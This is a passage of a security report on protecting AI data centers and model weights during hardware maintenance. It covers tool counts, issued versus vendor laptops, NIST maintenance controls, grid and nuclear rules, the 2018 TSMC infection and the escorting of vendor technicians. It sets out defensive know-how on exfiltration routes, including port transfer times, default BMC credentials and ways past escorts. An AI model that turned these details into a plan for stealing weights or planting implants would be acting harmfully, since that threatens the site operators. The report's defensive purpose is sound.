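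Across both groups, 33 sponges were misplaced. Thirty were in the trash, on the floor or elsewhere outside the patient. The other three were inside patients in the group with scanners, and the teams found them before the patients left the room. The trial was far too small to show whether scanning reduces the number of sponges left in patients after surgery.

The best evidence on that question comes from the Mayo Clinic, which introduced coded sponges in all its operating rooms at once. Before then, staff left a sponge in a patient every 64 days on average, according to Cima, Kollengode and colleagues (2011) in *Using a Data-Matrix–Coded Sponge Counting System Across a Surgical Practice*. In the next 18 months, they performed 87,404 procedures with almost 1.9 million coded sponges and left none behind. At the old rate, they would have left eight or nine. Three times, staff recorded the manual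 count as correct but the scanner showed a sponge outstanding, and the team found it before the procedure ended. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the Mayo system, one code on the packaging registered all five or ten sponges in a pack, but staff had to scan each sponge individually on the way out. The same method would suit tool kits. A technician could sign out a whole kit with one scan, then scan every tool at the end of the job, when the check matters most.

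There is less evidence for radio tags. *Retained surgical sponges* includes nine cases in which staff used radio-frequency detection. The detector found the sponge in eight, but staff ignored the alarm in one of those.

Tools should be easier to count than sponges, which are soft, look alike and get soaked in blood. But technicians may count less carefully than surgical teams, who know that a mistake could kill the patient, because a missing screwdriver may seem only a nuisance. The surgical figures are a guide to the kinds of error to expect, but give only a rough range for how often they happen.

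### How many false alarms a server hall would have

Suppose technicians in a 100,000-GPU cluster do 25 jobs a day. That is about twice the estimated number of GPU replacements, to allow for work on cables, drives and cooling. Suppose also that each job involves 30 items and that staff miscount one item in 1,000:

**25 jobs × 30 items × 0.1% = 0.75 discrepancies per day, or about 274 per year**

About 3% of jobs would end with a discrepancy. The 0.1% is an assumption, but we can check it roughly against the trial by Greenberg and colleagues because its teams used an average of 29 sponges per operation. The table applies the trial's rates to the same 25 jobs. The last column uses the trial's average of about 13 minutes to resolve a discrepancy.

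| Error rate per item | Discrepancies per year | Hours per year to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (miscounts found by hand counting) | 64 | 14 |
| 0.1% (assumed) | 274 | 59 |
| 0.3% (miscounts and misplaced sponges found by hand counting) | 829 | 180 |
| 0.7% (miscounts and misplaced sponges found with bar codes) | 2,014 | 436 |

Better detection produces more alarms, so a site that introduces scanners should expect its figures to get worse at first.

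Nearly all of these alarms would have innocent causes. If a dishonest technician left one listed item behind each year and the count detected it, one alarm in 275 would come from a deliberate act. Even at the 1.6% rate that Egorova and colleagues found, only four or five of the 274 alarms would involve a tool left in a server, and most of those would be accidents.

Searches would take a manageable amount of time, about a week and a half of one person's work per year at the assumed rate. Routine counting would take much longer. The hand-counting teams in the trial spent 8.6 minutes per operation on all their counts, and at that pace, counting for 25 jobs a day would take about 1,300 hours a year. Kits with cut-outs should reduce this considerably, since it takes only seconds to see that a tray is full.

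A bigger problem is that people stop taking alarms seriously. A supervisor who has dealt with 200 harmless discrepancies will expect the next one to be harmless too, and will be tempted to close the ticket. Several measures would help:

- A second person recounts before anyone raises the alarm, which should clear up most simple miscounts.
- The site removes rarely used tools from its standard kits. Cutting 30 items to 15 would halve the number of alarms.
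- Someone reviews the discrepancies together each month. Among 50 technicians, 274 alarms a year is five or six each, so a person with 15 deserves a closer look.
- Auditors secretly remove a tool from a few kits and record how often the next count detects it. Real losses are too rare for a site to measure its detection rate any other way.

### What a count cannot find

Even a perfect count covers only the items on the list, so it would miss a covert device that a technician carried in a pocket and left in a rack.

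An altered tool also passes the count, because a flashlight with a storage chip hidden in its handle fits the same cut-out as an ordinary flashlight. Engraved marks and bar codes are little help against a deliberate swap, because a person who can build the device can copy the mark. The Air Force rules leave this gap because they are meant for mechanics who forget their tools.

Tool control indirectly makes smuggling harder. If the site supplies every tool and bans personal ones, a technician has no legitimate reason to carry any other tool or device, so a guard or escort who finds one can treat it as a violation without working out what it does. Keeping the kits on site also gives outsiders less opportunity to alter the tools.

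Other checks have to cover what the count misses. Spare parts are supposed to stay in the hall, so they need serial-number records. The maintenance-tool control published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes inspecting tools for improper modifications. This is fairly simple for a solid steel screwdriver, but much harder for a laptop or an inspection scope with its own memory.

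## Whose laptops and test equipment may be connected to the servers?

Unlike a screwdriver, a laptop may be able to copy a server's drives or replace its firmware. How much it can do depends on which port the technician uses and which passwords are stored on the laptop.

### Five ways to reach a broken server

Lenovo's *Compute tray front view* lists the connectors on the front of a GB300 tray: one network port for the BMC, another for the server's operating system, a USB port, a small serial port, a display connector and eight drive bays. Most of the routes in the table below use one of these.

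| Route | What a connected device can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Management network, which leads to the BMC | Sensor readings, parts inventory, event logs, a live view of the server's screen | Power, startup settings, firmware, BMC accounts |
| Serial console, a text-only connection | Startup messages and any text the login permits | Startup settings and anything else the login permits |
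| Crash cart | Whatever appears on the screen | The same as the serial console |
| Bootable diagnostic drive, which starts the server from its own software | The state of the hardware and any unencrypted drive | The contents of the drives and sometimes firmware |
| Dedicated tester | Anything from the brightness of a fiber to all the traffic on a link | Usually nothing, though a chip programmer can rewrite firmware |

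The BMC offers the most control. On the DGX B300, an NVIDIA server with eight GPUs, it provides a remote screen and keyboard that work as if attached to the machine. It can also present a file to the server as if someone had inserted a disc. NVIDIA (2025) recommends an isolated management network with a firewall. Until someone completes the first setup, the BMC's username and password are both "admin".

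How many trays a laptop can reach also depends on where the technician plugs it in. According to NVIDIA, a switch at the top of a GB200 rack connects all the BMCs in the compute trays to the management network. A laptop on that switch could try to log in to every tray in the rack, while a laptop cabled straight to one tray's BMC port should reach only that tray.

Port speed also matters because model weights are large. The table gives the minimum time each kind of port would take to move one terabyte.

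| Port | Speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Serial port at the default speed of NVIDIA's NVLink switches | 115,200 bits per second | 2.8 years |
| Operating system port on a GB300 tray | 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| USB 3.0 port | 5 gigabits per second | 33 minutes |

A serial cable is therefore the safest connection for a vendor who only needs to read error messages. It still carries some risk, because a password can cross it in a fraction of a second and a typed command could start a faster transfer through another port. One server can hold a lot of data worth copying; the DGX B300, for example, has about 31 terabytes of cache drives. The drives can encrypt their contents, but encryption doesn't protect against software that runs on the server while they are unlocked.

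### What technicians need when remote tools fail

If the BMC works but its network connection doesn't, a laptop cabled to the BMC port is enough. If the BMC has failed but the server still runs, staff can log in to the operating system over the ordinary network. They need a crash cart or a serial cable when neither method works, or when the BMC has lost its network address and someone has to enter a new one at startup. The DGX B300's BMC is on a replaceable module, so technicians can also swap the module.

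A diagnostic drive is useful when the operating system won't start, or when a test has to run without it. Rodriguez's *HGX2 Field Diagnostics Tool* describes a USB drive for testing an older type of NVIDIA server, whose GPUs technicians could not easily move to another machine for comparison. Newer servers rarely need the physical drive. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists network booting among the features of GB300 servers, so the site can supply the same diagnostic software from its own computer. The BMC's virtual disc is another option, and a USB drive is necessary only if both have failed.

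Optical links are an exception. Software can detect a weak signal but can't always show whether the cause is a dirty connector or a damaged fiber, so technicians will still need scopes and light meters at the rack. The site can choose models without wireless connections or removable storage.

Technicians also bring laptops to collect logs for the vendor. In Lenovo's *Collecting service data*, the technician cables a laptop to the BMC and operating system ports, copies NVIDIA's NVDebug tool onto the laptop, and enters usernames and passwords for the BMC and the operating system. Collecting logs from one tray takes about ten minutes and produces a ZIP file.

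To collect from several trays at once, the technician also installs a login key and changes a settings file so that one account can run any command as administrator without a password. Lenovo's instructions don't include a step for undoing these changes, so a site should add one to avoid leaving the tray easier to break into than it was before the repair.

NVDebug connects to the BMC over the network, so staff should be able to run it from a fixed server on the management network. They would then need a laptop only when that network is down.

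### What NIST requires of maintenance tools

NIST's control on maintenance tools is MA-3 in its catalog of security controls, SP 800-53. The basic control requires an organization to approve, control and monitor the use of maintenance tools, and to review the approved tools at intervals it chooses. Six optional enhancements add more specific requirements. The table summarizes them from FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)*, which reproduces the NIST text, and gives an example of each for a server hall.

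| Enhancement | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect tools | Inspect tools for improper or unauthorized modifications | Compare a laptop's software with the approved copy |
| 2. Inspect media | Check media that hold diagnostic programs for malicious code before use | Scan a USB drive on a separate machine |
| 3. Prevent unauthorized removal | Verify that equipment holds none of the organization's information, wipe or destroy it, keep it on site, or get an exemption from a designated person | Keep diagnostic laptops in the building |
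| 4. Restricted tool use | Let only authorized personnel use the tools | Unlock a laptop only for the technician named on the ticket |
| 5. Execution with privilege | Monitor tools that run with increased privilege | Record the commands a diagnostic program runs as administrator |
| 6. Software updates and patches | Inspect tools to ensure that they have the latest updates | Rebuild the laptop's software after a security fix |

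FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, includes the basic control and the first three enhancements in its two stricter classes, C and D. No class includes the other three. A cloud provider can therefore meet FedRAMP's baseline without monitoring what a vendor's program does with administrator rights, which is a serious gap for software as powerful as NVDebug.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security publishes a version of the same controls with explanations. It counts cloud-based tools and packet sniffers, which record network traffic, as maintenance tools, but not anything that is part of the system itself, such as the monitoring port of a network switch. A crash cart is a maintenance tool by this definition, but a server's own BMC presumably is not.

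A neighboring control, MA-4, covers maintenance over a network and contains one of the strictest requirements. Its third enhancement requires that remote maintenance come from a computer with security comparable to that of the system under repair. Otherwise, the component must be disconnected and wiped before the work, then inspected and wiped again before it is reconnected. The Canadian text defines local maintenance as work by people who are physically present and not communicating across a network. A technician at the rack with a laptop plugged into the management switch is present but also communicating across a network, so neither definition clearly applies. A site can avoid this ambiguity by requiring comparable security from every laptop, wherever its user is.

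### Vendor's laptop, sealed laptop or issued laptop

Vendors generally prefer to bring their own laptops, which already have the right software and licenses. But the same laptop may have been plugged into another customer's servers that morning, and the site's staff know little about what is on it.

A site can reduce this risk by having staff check the laptop for malware at the entrance, record its serial number, and cover the ports that the job doesn't require with tamper-evident seals, which they check on the way out. The scan should catch common malware, but it is much less likely to catch malware written for a single target or hidden in the laptop's firmware. Staff also can't tell from an intact seal what the laptop copied through the port left open.

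Scanning also takes time. A 100,000-GPU cluster is estimated to need 11 GPU replacements a day. If a vendor brought a laptop to each one and each scan took 40 minutes, the site would do more than seven hours of scanning a day. The site could split the scans among several machines, but technicians would still have to wait.

| Policy | Malware coming in | Data going out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
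| Vendor brings its own laptop | Depends entirely on the vendor | Almost no control | Little for the site |
| Site scans and seals the vendor's laptop | Catches most known malware | Seals limit the ports, but the drive still leaves | Delay at every visit |
| Site issues the laptop | Site controls the software | Laptop stays in the building | Site has to maintain the laptops and agree on software with vendors |

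Both policies that admit vendor laptops make MA-3's third enhancement hard to meet when the technician leaves. The site would have to verify that the laptop holds none of its information, but the drive may be encrypted and may contain other customers' logs, which the vendor cannot show. Few vendors would let the site wipe or keep the machine. The remaining option is an exemption, but the rule offers little protection if the site has to grant 11 exemptions a day.

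Technicians should use issued laptops by default. Scanned and sealed equipment makes sense for rare jobs, such as those that need a specialized tester the site uses once a year. An unscanned vendor laptop should not be connected to a server or the management network, although the technician could use it outside the hall to read manuals.

The number of laptops needed is manageable. If all 25 daily jobs in the cluster need one, and each job ties up a laptop for four hours, including preparation and wiping, the total is 100 laptop-hours a day. About four laptops would be in use at any time if work continues around the clock, or 13 if the site confines repairs to an eight-hour shift. Twenty laptops would leave some in reserve and cost far less than a single GPU rack.

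### How an issued laptop works

The site starts by installing the same fixed software image, a complete copy of the operating system and approved diagnostic programs, on every laptop. The image includes a web browser for the BMC, a serial terminal and the vendors' test programs, but no email or office software. Two people approve each new version, and the laptop checks the image's digital signature before starting. To meet the sixth enhancement of MA-3, staff rebuild the image when a program needs an update. Technicians cannot install anything themselves.

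The laptop has no internal drive. It loads the image from read-only media or the site's network and runs entirely in memory, so everything the technician collects is lost when the power goes off. Staff also remove the wireless card, camera and microphone. The laptop's firmware chips could still hold malware or a small amount of data, so the site needs to check them separately.

Passwords should last for one job and work only on the tray named in the repair ticket. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security similarly suggests that outside maintenance staff may receive credentials valid for a single use or a very short time. A stolen password would then be useless by the next day. An escort may notice a technician opening the wrong server, but restricting the password to one tray is more reliable.

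Logs can leave only through a collection server, which is the one place the laptop can send files. Software there checks each file's type and size, and a member of staff approves its release to the vendor. With a limit of 50 megabytes per job, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take 20,000 jobs, or about five years at 11 a day. Passwords and encryption keys are small enough to fit in any log, so the software also has to search for those. These checks work less well on a log in a secret format, which the reviewer can't read.

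Between jobs, the laptop stays in a locked cabinet inside the secure area, and technicians sign it out when they need it. When it comes back, staff turn it off to clear the memory, compare its firmware with a known good copy, and cancel the passwords issued for the job. A laptop that has left the building or gone missing for a few hours doesn't go back into use.

Issued laptops create a new risk because they are all set up from the same disk image. A vendor's infected laptop might be connected to a few trays at one site, but an infected image could reach every tray that technicians repair, about 4,000 a year. An attacker who learns that a site has banned vendor laptops will therefore try to break into the computer that builds the image. That computer needs at least as much protection as the servers and should have no internet connection.

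### When vendors need secret software

The most serious objection to issued laptops is that vendors use diagnostic software that they license only to certain people or refuse to disclose. Technicians download NVDebug, for example, from NVIDIA's NVOnline portal. A site that can't run the vendor's tests may also have trouble getting a replacement. NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023), an older document, warns that leaving out the field diagnostic log may delay a return.

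These programs also need deep access to the system. The field diagnostic that NVIDIA (2023) describes for older GPUs adds a module to the core of the operating system, requires the normal NVIDIA driver to be off, and writes a binary log for NVIDIA's engineers. For the DGX Spark, a desktop machine, NVIDIA's *Get the Right Support for Your DGX Spark* tells users to turn off Secure Boot, which allows only approved software to start. They then run the test as administrator for about 30 minutes. Data center tests may have different requirements, so a site should ask about them before signing a contract.

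The vendor needs the field diagnostic and NVDebug on site, but someone else can own the computer that runs them. The field diagnostic runs on the server itself, and Lenovo's instructions for NVDebug refer only to a client device onto which the user copies the tool.

For licensed software, the vendor can register a license to the issued laptop. For secret software, the vendor can supply an encrypted package that the technician unlocks for one session. The site can't inspect the code, but it controls which server the code runs on and which files leave. If the license is tied to a particular computer, the site can keep that computer in its cabinet while the vendor still owns it, then destroy its storage when the contract ends. MA-3 explicitly allows a site to keep equipment instead of inspecting it on exit.

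Warranty terms might still be an obstacle. NVIDIA voids the DGX B300's hardware warranty if anyone other than its own field engineers or its partners' staff installs the system. That condition applies to people rather than laptops, but another vendor could restrict both.

The site has to trust the vendor's program, which may run as administrator with some of the server's checks switched off. This requires less extra trust than it may seem, because the same company usually wrote the GPU's firmware and driver. Allowing the vendor's laptop as well means trusting the technician who carries it and every network it has joined. After running the program, staff need to turn the checks back on and confirm that they work, as another NIST control, MA-2, requires after any repair. Attestation can help with this.

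### Temporary devices on the power grid

North American electric utilities face a similar problem when technicians plug laptops into substation equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets their rules, classifies such a laptop as a transient cyber asset, meaning a device that can transfer executable code and stays connected for 30 days or less.

The rules treat the utility's devices and the vendor's differently. *CIP-003-8 Section 5* (Georgoulis, 2025) summarizes the rules for low-impact sites, where a cyberattack would do the least harm to the grid. They require the utility to keep malware off its own devices with antivirus software, a list of permitted programs, or another method. For a vendor's device, the utility reviews the vendor's precautions, such as how current the antivirus software is or whether the laptop runs from read-only media. At higher-impact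 sites, the standard CIP-010 also requires utilities to authorize who may use their own devices, where and for what purpose, and to protect those devices from unauthorized use.

For vendor laptops, the utility mostly reviews the vendor's own security work, so it could miss an infection that the vendor's antivirus software also missed. Even this review can be too much for smaller sites. Georgoulis, an analyst at the regional grid regulator Texas RE, lists limited training and the difficulty of carrying out effective plans for these devices among the problems seen at low-impact sites.

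The grid rules also focus on keeping malware out, because utilities mainly fear blackouts. They do little to stop data from leaving on a laptop, so an AI data center that adopted them unchanged would have some protection against sabotage but very little against theft.

Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved eleven revised NERC standards, which take effect on April 1, 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) lists CIP-010 as one of the two standards with the most significant changes to daily operations. The revisions are mainly about virtual machines, but part of the order is relevant to diagnostic equipment. FERC (2026) wants oversight, consistency and alternative protections when a utility claims an exception because a system can't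 meet a requirement. Data center operators will hear the same claim about testers that can't run antivirus software, and should ask for an alternative protection each time.

### Portable devices in nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have stricter rules for both laptops and storage devices. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organization, sets them out in its template for plant security plans. NEI's *Portable Media Scanning Stations / Kiosk Cyber Security Controls Evaluation Template* (2018) summarizes them as requiring plants to authorize and monitor each device's access and keep the device as secure as the equipment it serves. A mobile device must also stay within one security level, so a laptop used on office computers cannot then be used on a reactor's safety systems.

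A data center could adopt the one-level rule with little effort by keeping separate laptops for the server hall, the cooling equipment and the office. A laptop that picked up malware from a pump controller would then never be connected to a GPU server.

Plants move files and software through scanning kiosks, which check a drive for malware before anyone connects it to plant equipment. The guidance recommends more than one scanning engine (or a list of permitted files), and at least one engine that looks for suspicious behavior as well as known malware. NEI warns that attackers can use the kiosk itself, because every drive passes through it. It notes that many plants had not classed their kiosks as critical equipment, and calls for kiosks to be physically protected and kept off outside networks. The computer that builds a data center's laptop image has the same weakness.

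NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* is probably too confident in concluding that these measures leave plants well protected against attacks like Stuxnet. Stuxnet exploited software flaws that were unknown at the time, and the kiosk scanners mainly detect known malware, according to NEI's own guidance. The rules on authorization and movement between levels probably protect a plant against such an attacker better than the scanners do. NEI also represents plant owners and has lobbied to narrow the federal cybersecurity rule, so it has an interest in presenting existing protections as sufficient.

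### The TSMC infection of 2018

On August 3, 2018, a virus spread through factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. TSMC (2018) traced it to a mistake during software installation on a new chipmaking machine, and said the virus spread once staff connected the machine to the company's network. By the afternoon of August 5, TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected machines. SecurityWeek reported that the virus was a variant of WannaCry, the ransomware that had infected more than 200,000 users the year before, and that production stopped for two days.

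TSMC first expected the incident to cut its quarterly revenue by about 3%, or up to $255 million according to ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry* (2018). Most of that was revenue from delayed shipments, which the company expected to recover in the next quarter. In its annual report, TSMC reported a final loss of NT$2,596 million, or US$85 million.

The machine was already infected when it arrived, and TSMC's staff did not know. No one had to intend harm for this to happen. WannaCry was more than a year old by then, so an ordinary scan would very likely have found it. TSMC also acknowledged that its firewalls had failed to stop the spread, which allowed one infected machine to cause a company-wide problem.

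Afterwards, TSMC strengthened its firewalls and introduced an automated system that blocks the installation of unprotected machines. According to ITPro, the company had concluded that people will always make mistakes and wanted a check that didn't depend on them. A data center can similarly configure its management switches to block any device they don't recognize. If a technician forgets to have a laptop scanned, it won't connect. The same check should apply to new cooling units and power equipment, which often contain small computers.

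The chip industry has since moved some of this work to its suppliers through two standards from its trade association, SEMI. SEMI E187 sets basic security requirements for the computers inside new factory equipment, including their operating systems, network security, malware protection and security logs. SEMI E188 covers keeping malware out when suppliers deliver, install and service equipment, including scans before it joins the factory's network.

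A data center operator could write similar terms into its contracts with server and cooling suppliers. A supplier's scan would have caught something like WannaCry, but it doesn't protect the operator if the supplier is compromised or the malware is new, so the operator should still scan equipment on arrival and keep it on a separate network until it passes.

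## How are vendor technicians escorted, and what can an escort detect?

A vendor's technician still has to open the server, no matter who owns the laptop. The escort's job is to watch that work and stop it if something looks wrong. The protection this gives depends mainly on how well the escort understands the repair.

### A vendor visit from request to closed log

Suppose a GPU board has failed and, under the warranty, only the vendor may repair it. The vendor requests a visit at least a day ahead, citing the repair ticket and naming the technician, the tray and the planned work. Repairs usually take days anyway, so this notice should rarely cause a delay. The site should refuse any request without an open ticket, because RAND lists entry under cover of maintenance as an attack method.

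The vendor also sends a list of every tool, device and part the technician will bring, with serial numbers where they exist. The site crosses off whatever it can supply itself, and the remaining items form the declared equipment list. Anything else the technician carries stays in a locker outside the hall.

On arrival, reception compares the technician's photo ID with the name on the request. Reception should also phone the vendor on a number already on file, since a uniform and a correct ticket number don't prove that the vendor sent this person. The security rule for US nuclear plants in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires government-issued ID and requires plants to turn away anyone currently listed as barred in the industry's shared databases. Without a similar database, a technician banned from one data center for theft could be admitted to another.

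A supervisor assigns an escort who knows this type of repair. The escort and the technician go through the declared list item by item, then walk to the rack, where site staff have already turned off the tray and removed its drives. The escort stands where they can see both the technician's hands and the laptop screen, and follows a written list of steps. If the technician opens a different tray or plugs in an undeclared device, the escort stops the work and calls security.

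When the work in the rack is finished, the technician and the escort check the equipment against the list. The only differences should be one new board that is staying and one failed board that is leaving. The technician hands back the badge, and the escort records the time. The supervisor closes the log only if the ticket, the equipment list and the badge record agree.

Official rules differ on what the log should contain. The table compares two US nuclear rules with the visitor log in *Escorting Uncleared Personnel* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency (GCSB), and the maintenance record that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends.

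| Rule | What the log records |
|---|---|
| GCSB, Top Secret areas | Visitor's name and organization, person visited and contact details, date and time in and out |
| eCFR, nuclear power plants | Name, date, time, purpose, employer, citizenship, person visited |
| eCFR, a separate nuclear rule | The same, plus the escort's name and badge number; the site keeps the register for three years |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Date and time, work done, who did it, the escort's name, parts removed or replaced |

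Only the Canadian record covers parts, and none of the four includes tools or laptops. A data center should log those too, along with any password it issued for the job. It should also log the exact tray the technician worked on, so that investigators know which trays to open if they later suspect an implant.

### Who may enter alone, and who may escort

NIST's control PE-2(3) restricts unescorted access to people with a security clearance, a formal authorization, a need for access, or another credential that the organization defines.

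MA-5, the control for maintenance staff in FedRAMP's catalog, requires an organization to keep a list of authorized maintenance companies or people and to verify the authorization of anyone who works without an escort. For everyone else, the organization must designate supervisors who have both access rights and technical competence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security explains that this competence relates to the maintenance being done, so general IT training wouldn't qualify someone to supervise a GPU board replacement.

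The first enhancement of MA-5 has stricter rules for technicians who lack clearance or, in the US version, citizenship. Their escort must be fully cleared and technically qualified, and before work starts, staff must clear the system's memory and remove or disconnect its drives. This is practical for a failed compute tray, because the drives slide out of the front and GPU memory loses its contents without power, but not for the other 17 trays in a GB300 rack, which may still be running a model. When staff can't clear a component, the enhancement lets the organization define another safeguard, which here could be locked covers over the neighboring trays and their ports.

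FedRAMP includes the basic control in classes B, C and D, but only Class D requires the whole enhancement. A Class C provider must supply the qualified escort but need not clear storage. MA-5's fifth enhancement requires authorization for unescorted people who work near the system without touching it, such as cleaners and cooling engineers. No FedRAMP class includes this fifth enhancement, although the attackers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank got in by posing as janitors.

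New Zealand's rules for Top Secret areas are simpler. GCSB requires agencies to keep a current list of people who may enter alone. Anyone else needs an entry in the visitor log and an escort whose name is on the list. Agencies should display the list where staff inside the area can check it but people outside can't see it. The escort needs the right clearance but doesn't have to understand the visitor's work. The US nuclear plant rule is a little stricter, requiring escorts to be "generally knowledgeable" of the work, to report suspicious behavior, and to have a way to call security.

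Published escort ratios come from places where many visitors only attend meetings. The Department of Energy's *Escort Procedures for Visitors* (2024) allows one escort for up to five visitors at the department's headquarters buildings, or up to three in security areas. The escort must keep visitors in sight at all times and arrange more escorts if the group splits up. Nuclear plants set their own ratios in their security plans. The department is also moving toward local rules, and its *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) replaced eight older security orders with plans based on each site's risks.

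One escort for three visitors is too few around open servers. If one technician works at the front of a rack and another on the cables behind it, a single escort can't watch both. A better rule would be one escort for each side of a rack where someone is working. Two technicians lifting the same tray could share an escort.

### The SL5 rule

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has a much stricter version of PE-2(3) for "Red Zones", the hardened areas that contain every system with a network path to protected models. Only people with the highest of five vetting levels, SenL-5, may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort anyone else, including vendors and staff at the level just below, and the site logs all activity.

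The draft leaves open whether a vendor visit needs one SenL-5 escort or two. A technician who needs an escort presumably doesn't count as one of the two authorized people. If so, each vendor repair requires two SenL-5 holders in addition to the technician.

SenL-5 is designed for custodians of model weights. Candidates fill in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's clearance form, and investigators interview them and their references. The company rescreens them every 13 months, intensively monitors their use of protected systems, and restricts the work they may do after they leave.

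Few people who know how to repair a GPU server are likely to have this status. A site may therefore send a weight custodian who has never opened a server, which would satisfy the vetting rule but not MA-5's requirement for technical competence. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that there are limits to how thoroughly private companies can vet people, and that they may need help from the government.

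Requiring two people makes bribery harder. If one custodian in 1,000 worked for an attacker and the site paired custodians at random, both members of a pair would be corrupt about once in a million pairings. The protection is weaker if the same two people always work together, because an attacker then knows whom to recruit. NIST suggests rotating dual-authorization duties for this reason.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

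In July 2025, the newsroom ProPublica described a large escort program in which many escorts had the required clearance but lacked the necessary skills. For nearly a decade, Microsoft had used engineers abroad, including some in China, to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department required anyone who handled its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, so Microsoft had US workers with security clearances, known as digital escorts, enter the engineers' commands.

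Each job began with a ticket. The engineer and the escort met on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the work and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. It advertised escort positions starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a secret-level clearance, and certain technical skills were only preferred.

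One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that escorts would not know if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful. He said an escort can't prevent bad acts but does provide a recording and a witness. He also argued that the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

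Microsoft replied that its overseas staff had no direct access to customer data or systems and that escorts received specific training. It also described other safeguards, including automated code reviews and an internal process called Lockbox for judging whether a request was safe. Insight Global said it checked candidates' technical skills in interviews. Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the arrangement, but ProPublica later obtained the security plan the company had given the Defense Department and found no reference in it to foreign engineers.

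Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. In August, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon sent the company a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation. ProPublica reported that new Pentagon rules, issued in September, require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they give access to. Logs must record the escort's and engineer's identities and countries of origin, the commands executed and the settings changed.

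In December 2025, a new defense law banned anyone based in China or other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems, as Dudley and Burke (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. There is no public evidence that an escorted engineer did any damage. The Pentagon told ProPublica that it couldn't comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

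The skills gap would be just as much of a problem in a server hall. A site calls in a vendor's specialist because its own staff can't do the repair, so they may also struggle to judge whether the specialist is doing it properly. Cost pressure would be similar. A former Microsoft manager told ProPublica that hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly would have been too expensive. A data center operator that needs an escort for every vendor visit will also be tempted to hire whoever is cheapest.

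In other ways, the escort in the hall has a harder job. Digital escorts entered the commands themselves, so the company could keep a complete record for an expert to examine later. At the rack, the technician works by hand, and no log records exactly what happened. The technician can also leave a device behind or take a drive, which a remote engineer can't do.

Physical work is easier to follow than code, and an escort who can't read a script can still notice when a technician opens the wrong tray. Because the technician is on site, guards can also search their bag and police can arrest them.

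### What an escort at the rack would notice

The table compares a security guard with an escort who knows the hardware. Its entries are rough judgments because little published data exists on how often escorts detect tampering.

| Technician's action | Would a guard notice? | Would a skilled escort notice? | Additional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens another rack | Probably | Probably | A separate lock on each rack |
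| Pockets a drive | Possibly | Probably | Drive count and a search at the exit |
| Plugs in an undeclared USB device | Possibly | Probably | The server's log of attached hardware |
| Swaps a good cable for a doctored one | Unlikely | Possibly | Cables supplied by the site |
| Types a harmful command | Very unlikely | Possibly, with the screen in view | Recorded commands and a password limited to one tray |
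| Runs an altered diagnostic program | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Signed software on an issued laptop |
| Fits an altered board with a correct label | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Attestation, or opening the part |

A guard therefore helps prevent theft and wandering, but does little to stop the actions that would interest a state intelligence service. A technically skilled escort is better at spotting suspicious cabling and commands. Neither can see inside a chip or a program, so adding more escorts wouldn't reveal tampering there.

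The escort doesn't need to be able to do the repair alone. For a board replacement, it helps if the escort knows which screws and connectors are involved, which commands the technician will run, and what the inside of the tray should look like. A photograph of a correctly assembled tray would make an extra component much easier to spot. For unusual jobs, a guard could wear a camera while one of the site's hardware engineers watches from another room and tells the guard when to stop the work.

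Sites can test their escorts by having someone pose as a vendor's technician and try to leave a harmless dummy device in a rack or walk out with a marked drive. Measuring the detection rate reliably takes many tests. If escorts detect 24 of 30 attempts, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. But even a few tests are worthwhile, because each failure shows the site something specific to fix.

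### Attention during long jobs

Escorts also get tired and bored. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report whenever the hand made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, and many later experiments found a similar decline. Watching a repair is more varied than watching a dial, so an escort's attention may last longer, especially if the escort understands the work. But as with surgical counts, escorts are still likely to make more mistakes as a job drags on.

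It is even harder to stay alert for something that almost never happens. Suppose one vendor visit in 4,000 involved deliberate tampering, which would be about one a year in a 100,000-GPU cluster if vendors handled every GPU replacement. An escort who watched three visits a day for 220 days a year would attend 660 visits a year and encounter tampering about once every six years. The escort might never recognize a case in an entire career. Surprise tests also help here, because they give escorts something to find.

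Sites can also give the escort an active part in the repair, such as reading out serial numbers, ticking off each step and photographing the tray before the technician closes it. The escort should have no other work and no phone. On jobs that last several hours, a second escort can take over, but handovers can also cause errors, as with the rod in the Qantas engine. The change should preferably happen at a natural break, after both escorts have checked the equipment list.

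### Reviewing video afterwards

A camera keeps recording when an escort's attention lapses, and an expert can replay the footage slowly. Lambda, an AI cloud provider, keeps footage from cameras at its data center sites for at least 90 days. Customers can also pay for a dedicated cage around their servers and install their own badge readers and cameras, at angles they choose. A camera at the end of an aisle mostly shows the technician's back, so to record the technician's hands, the site needs one camera facing the front of the rack and another behind it.

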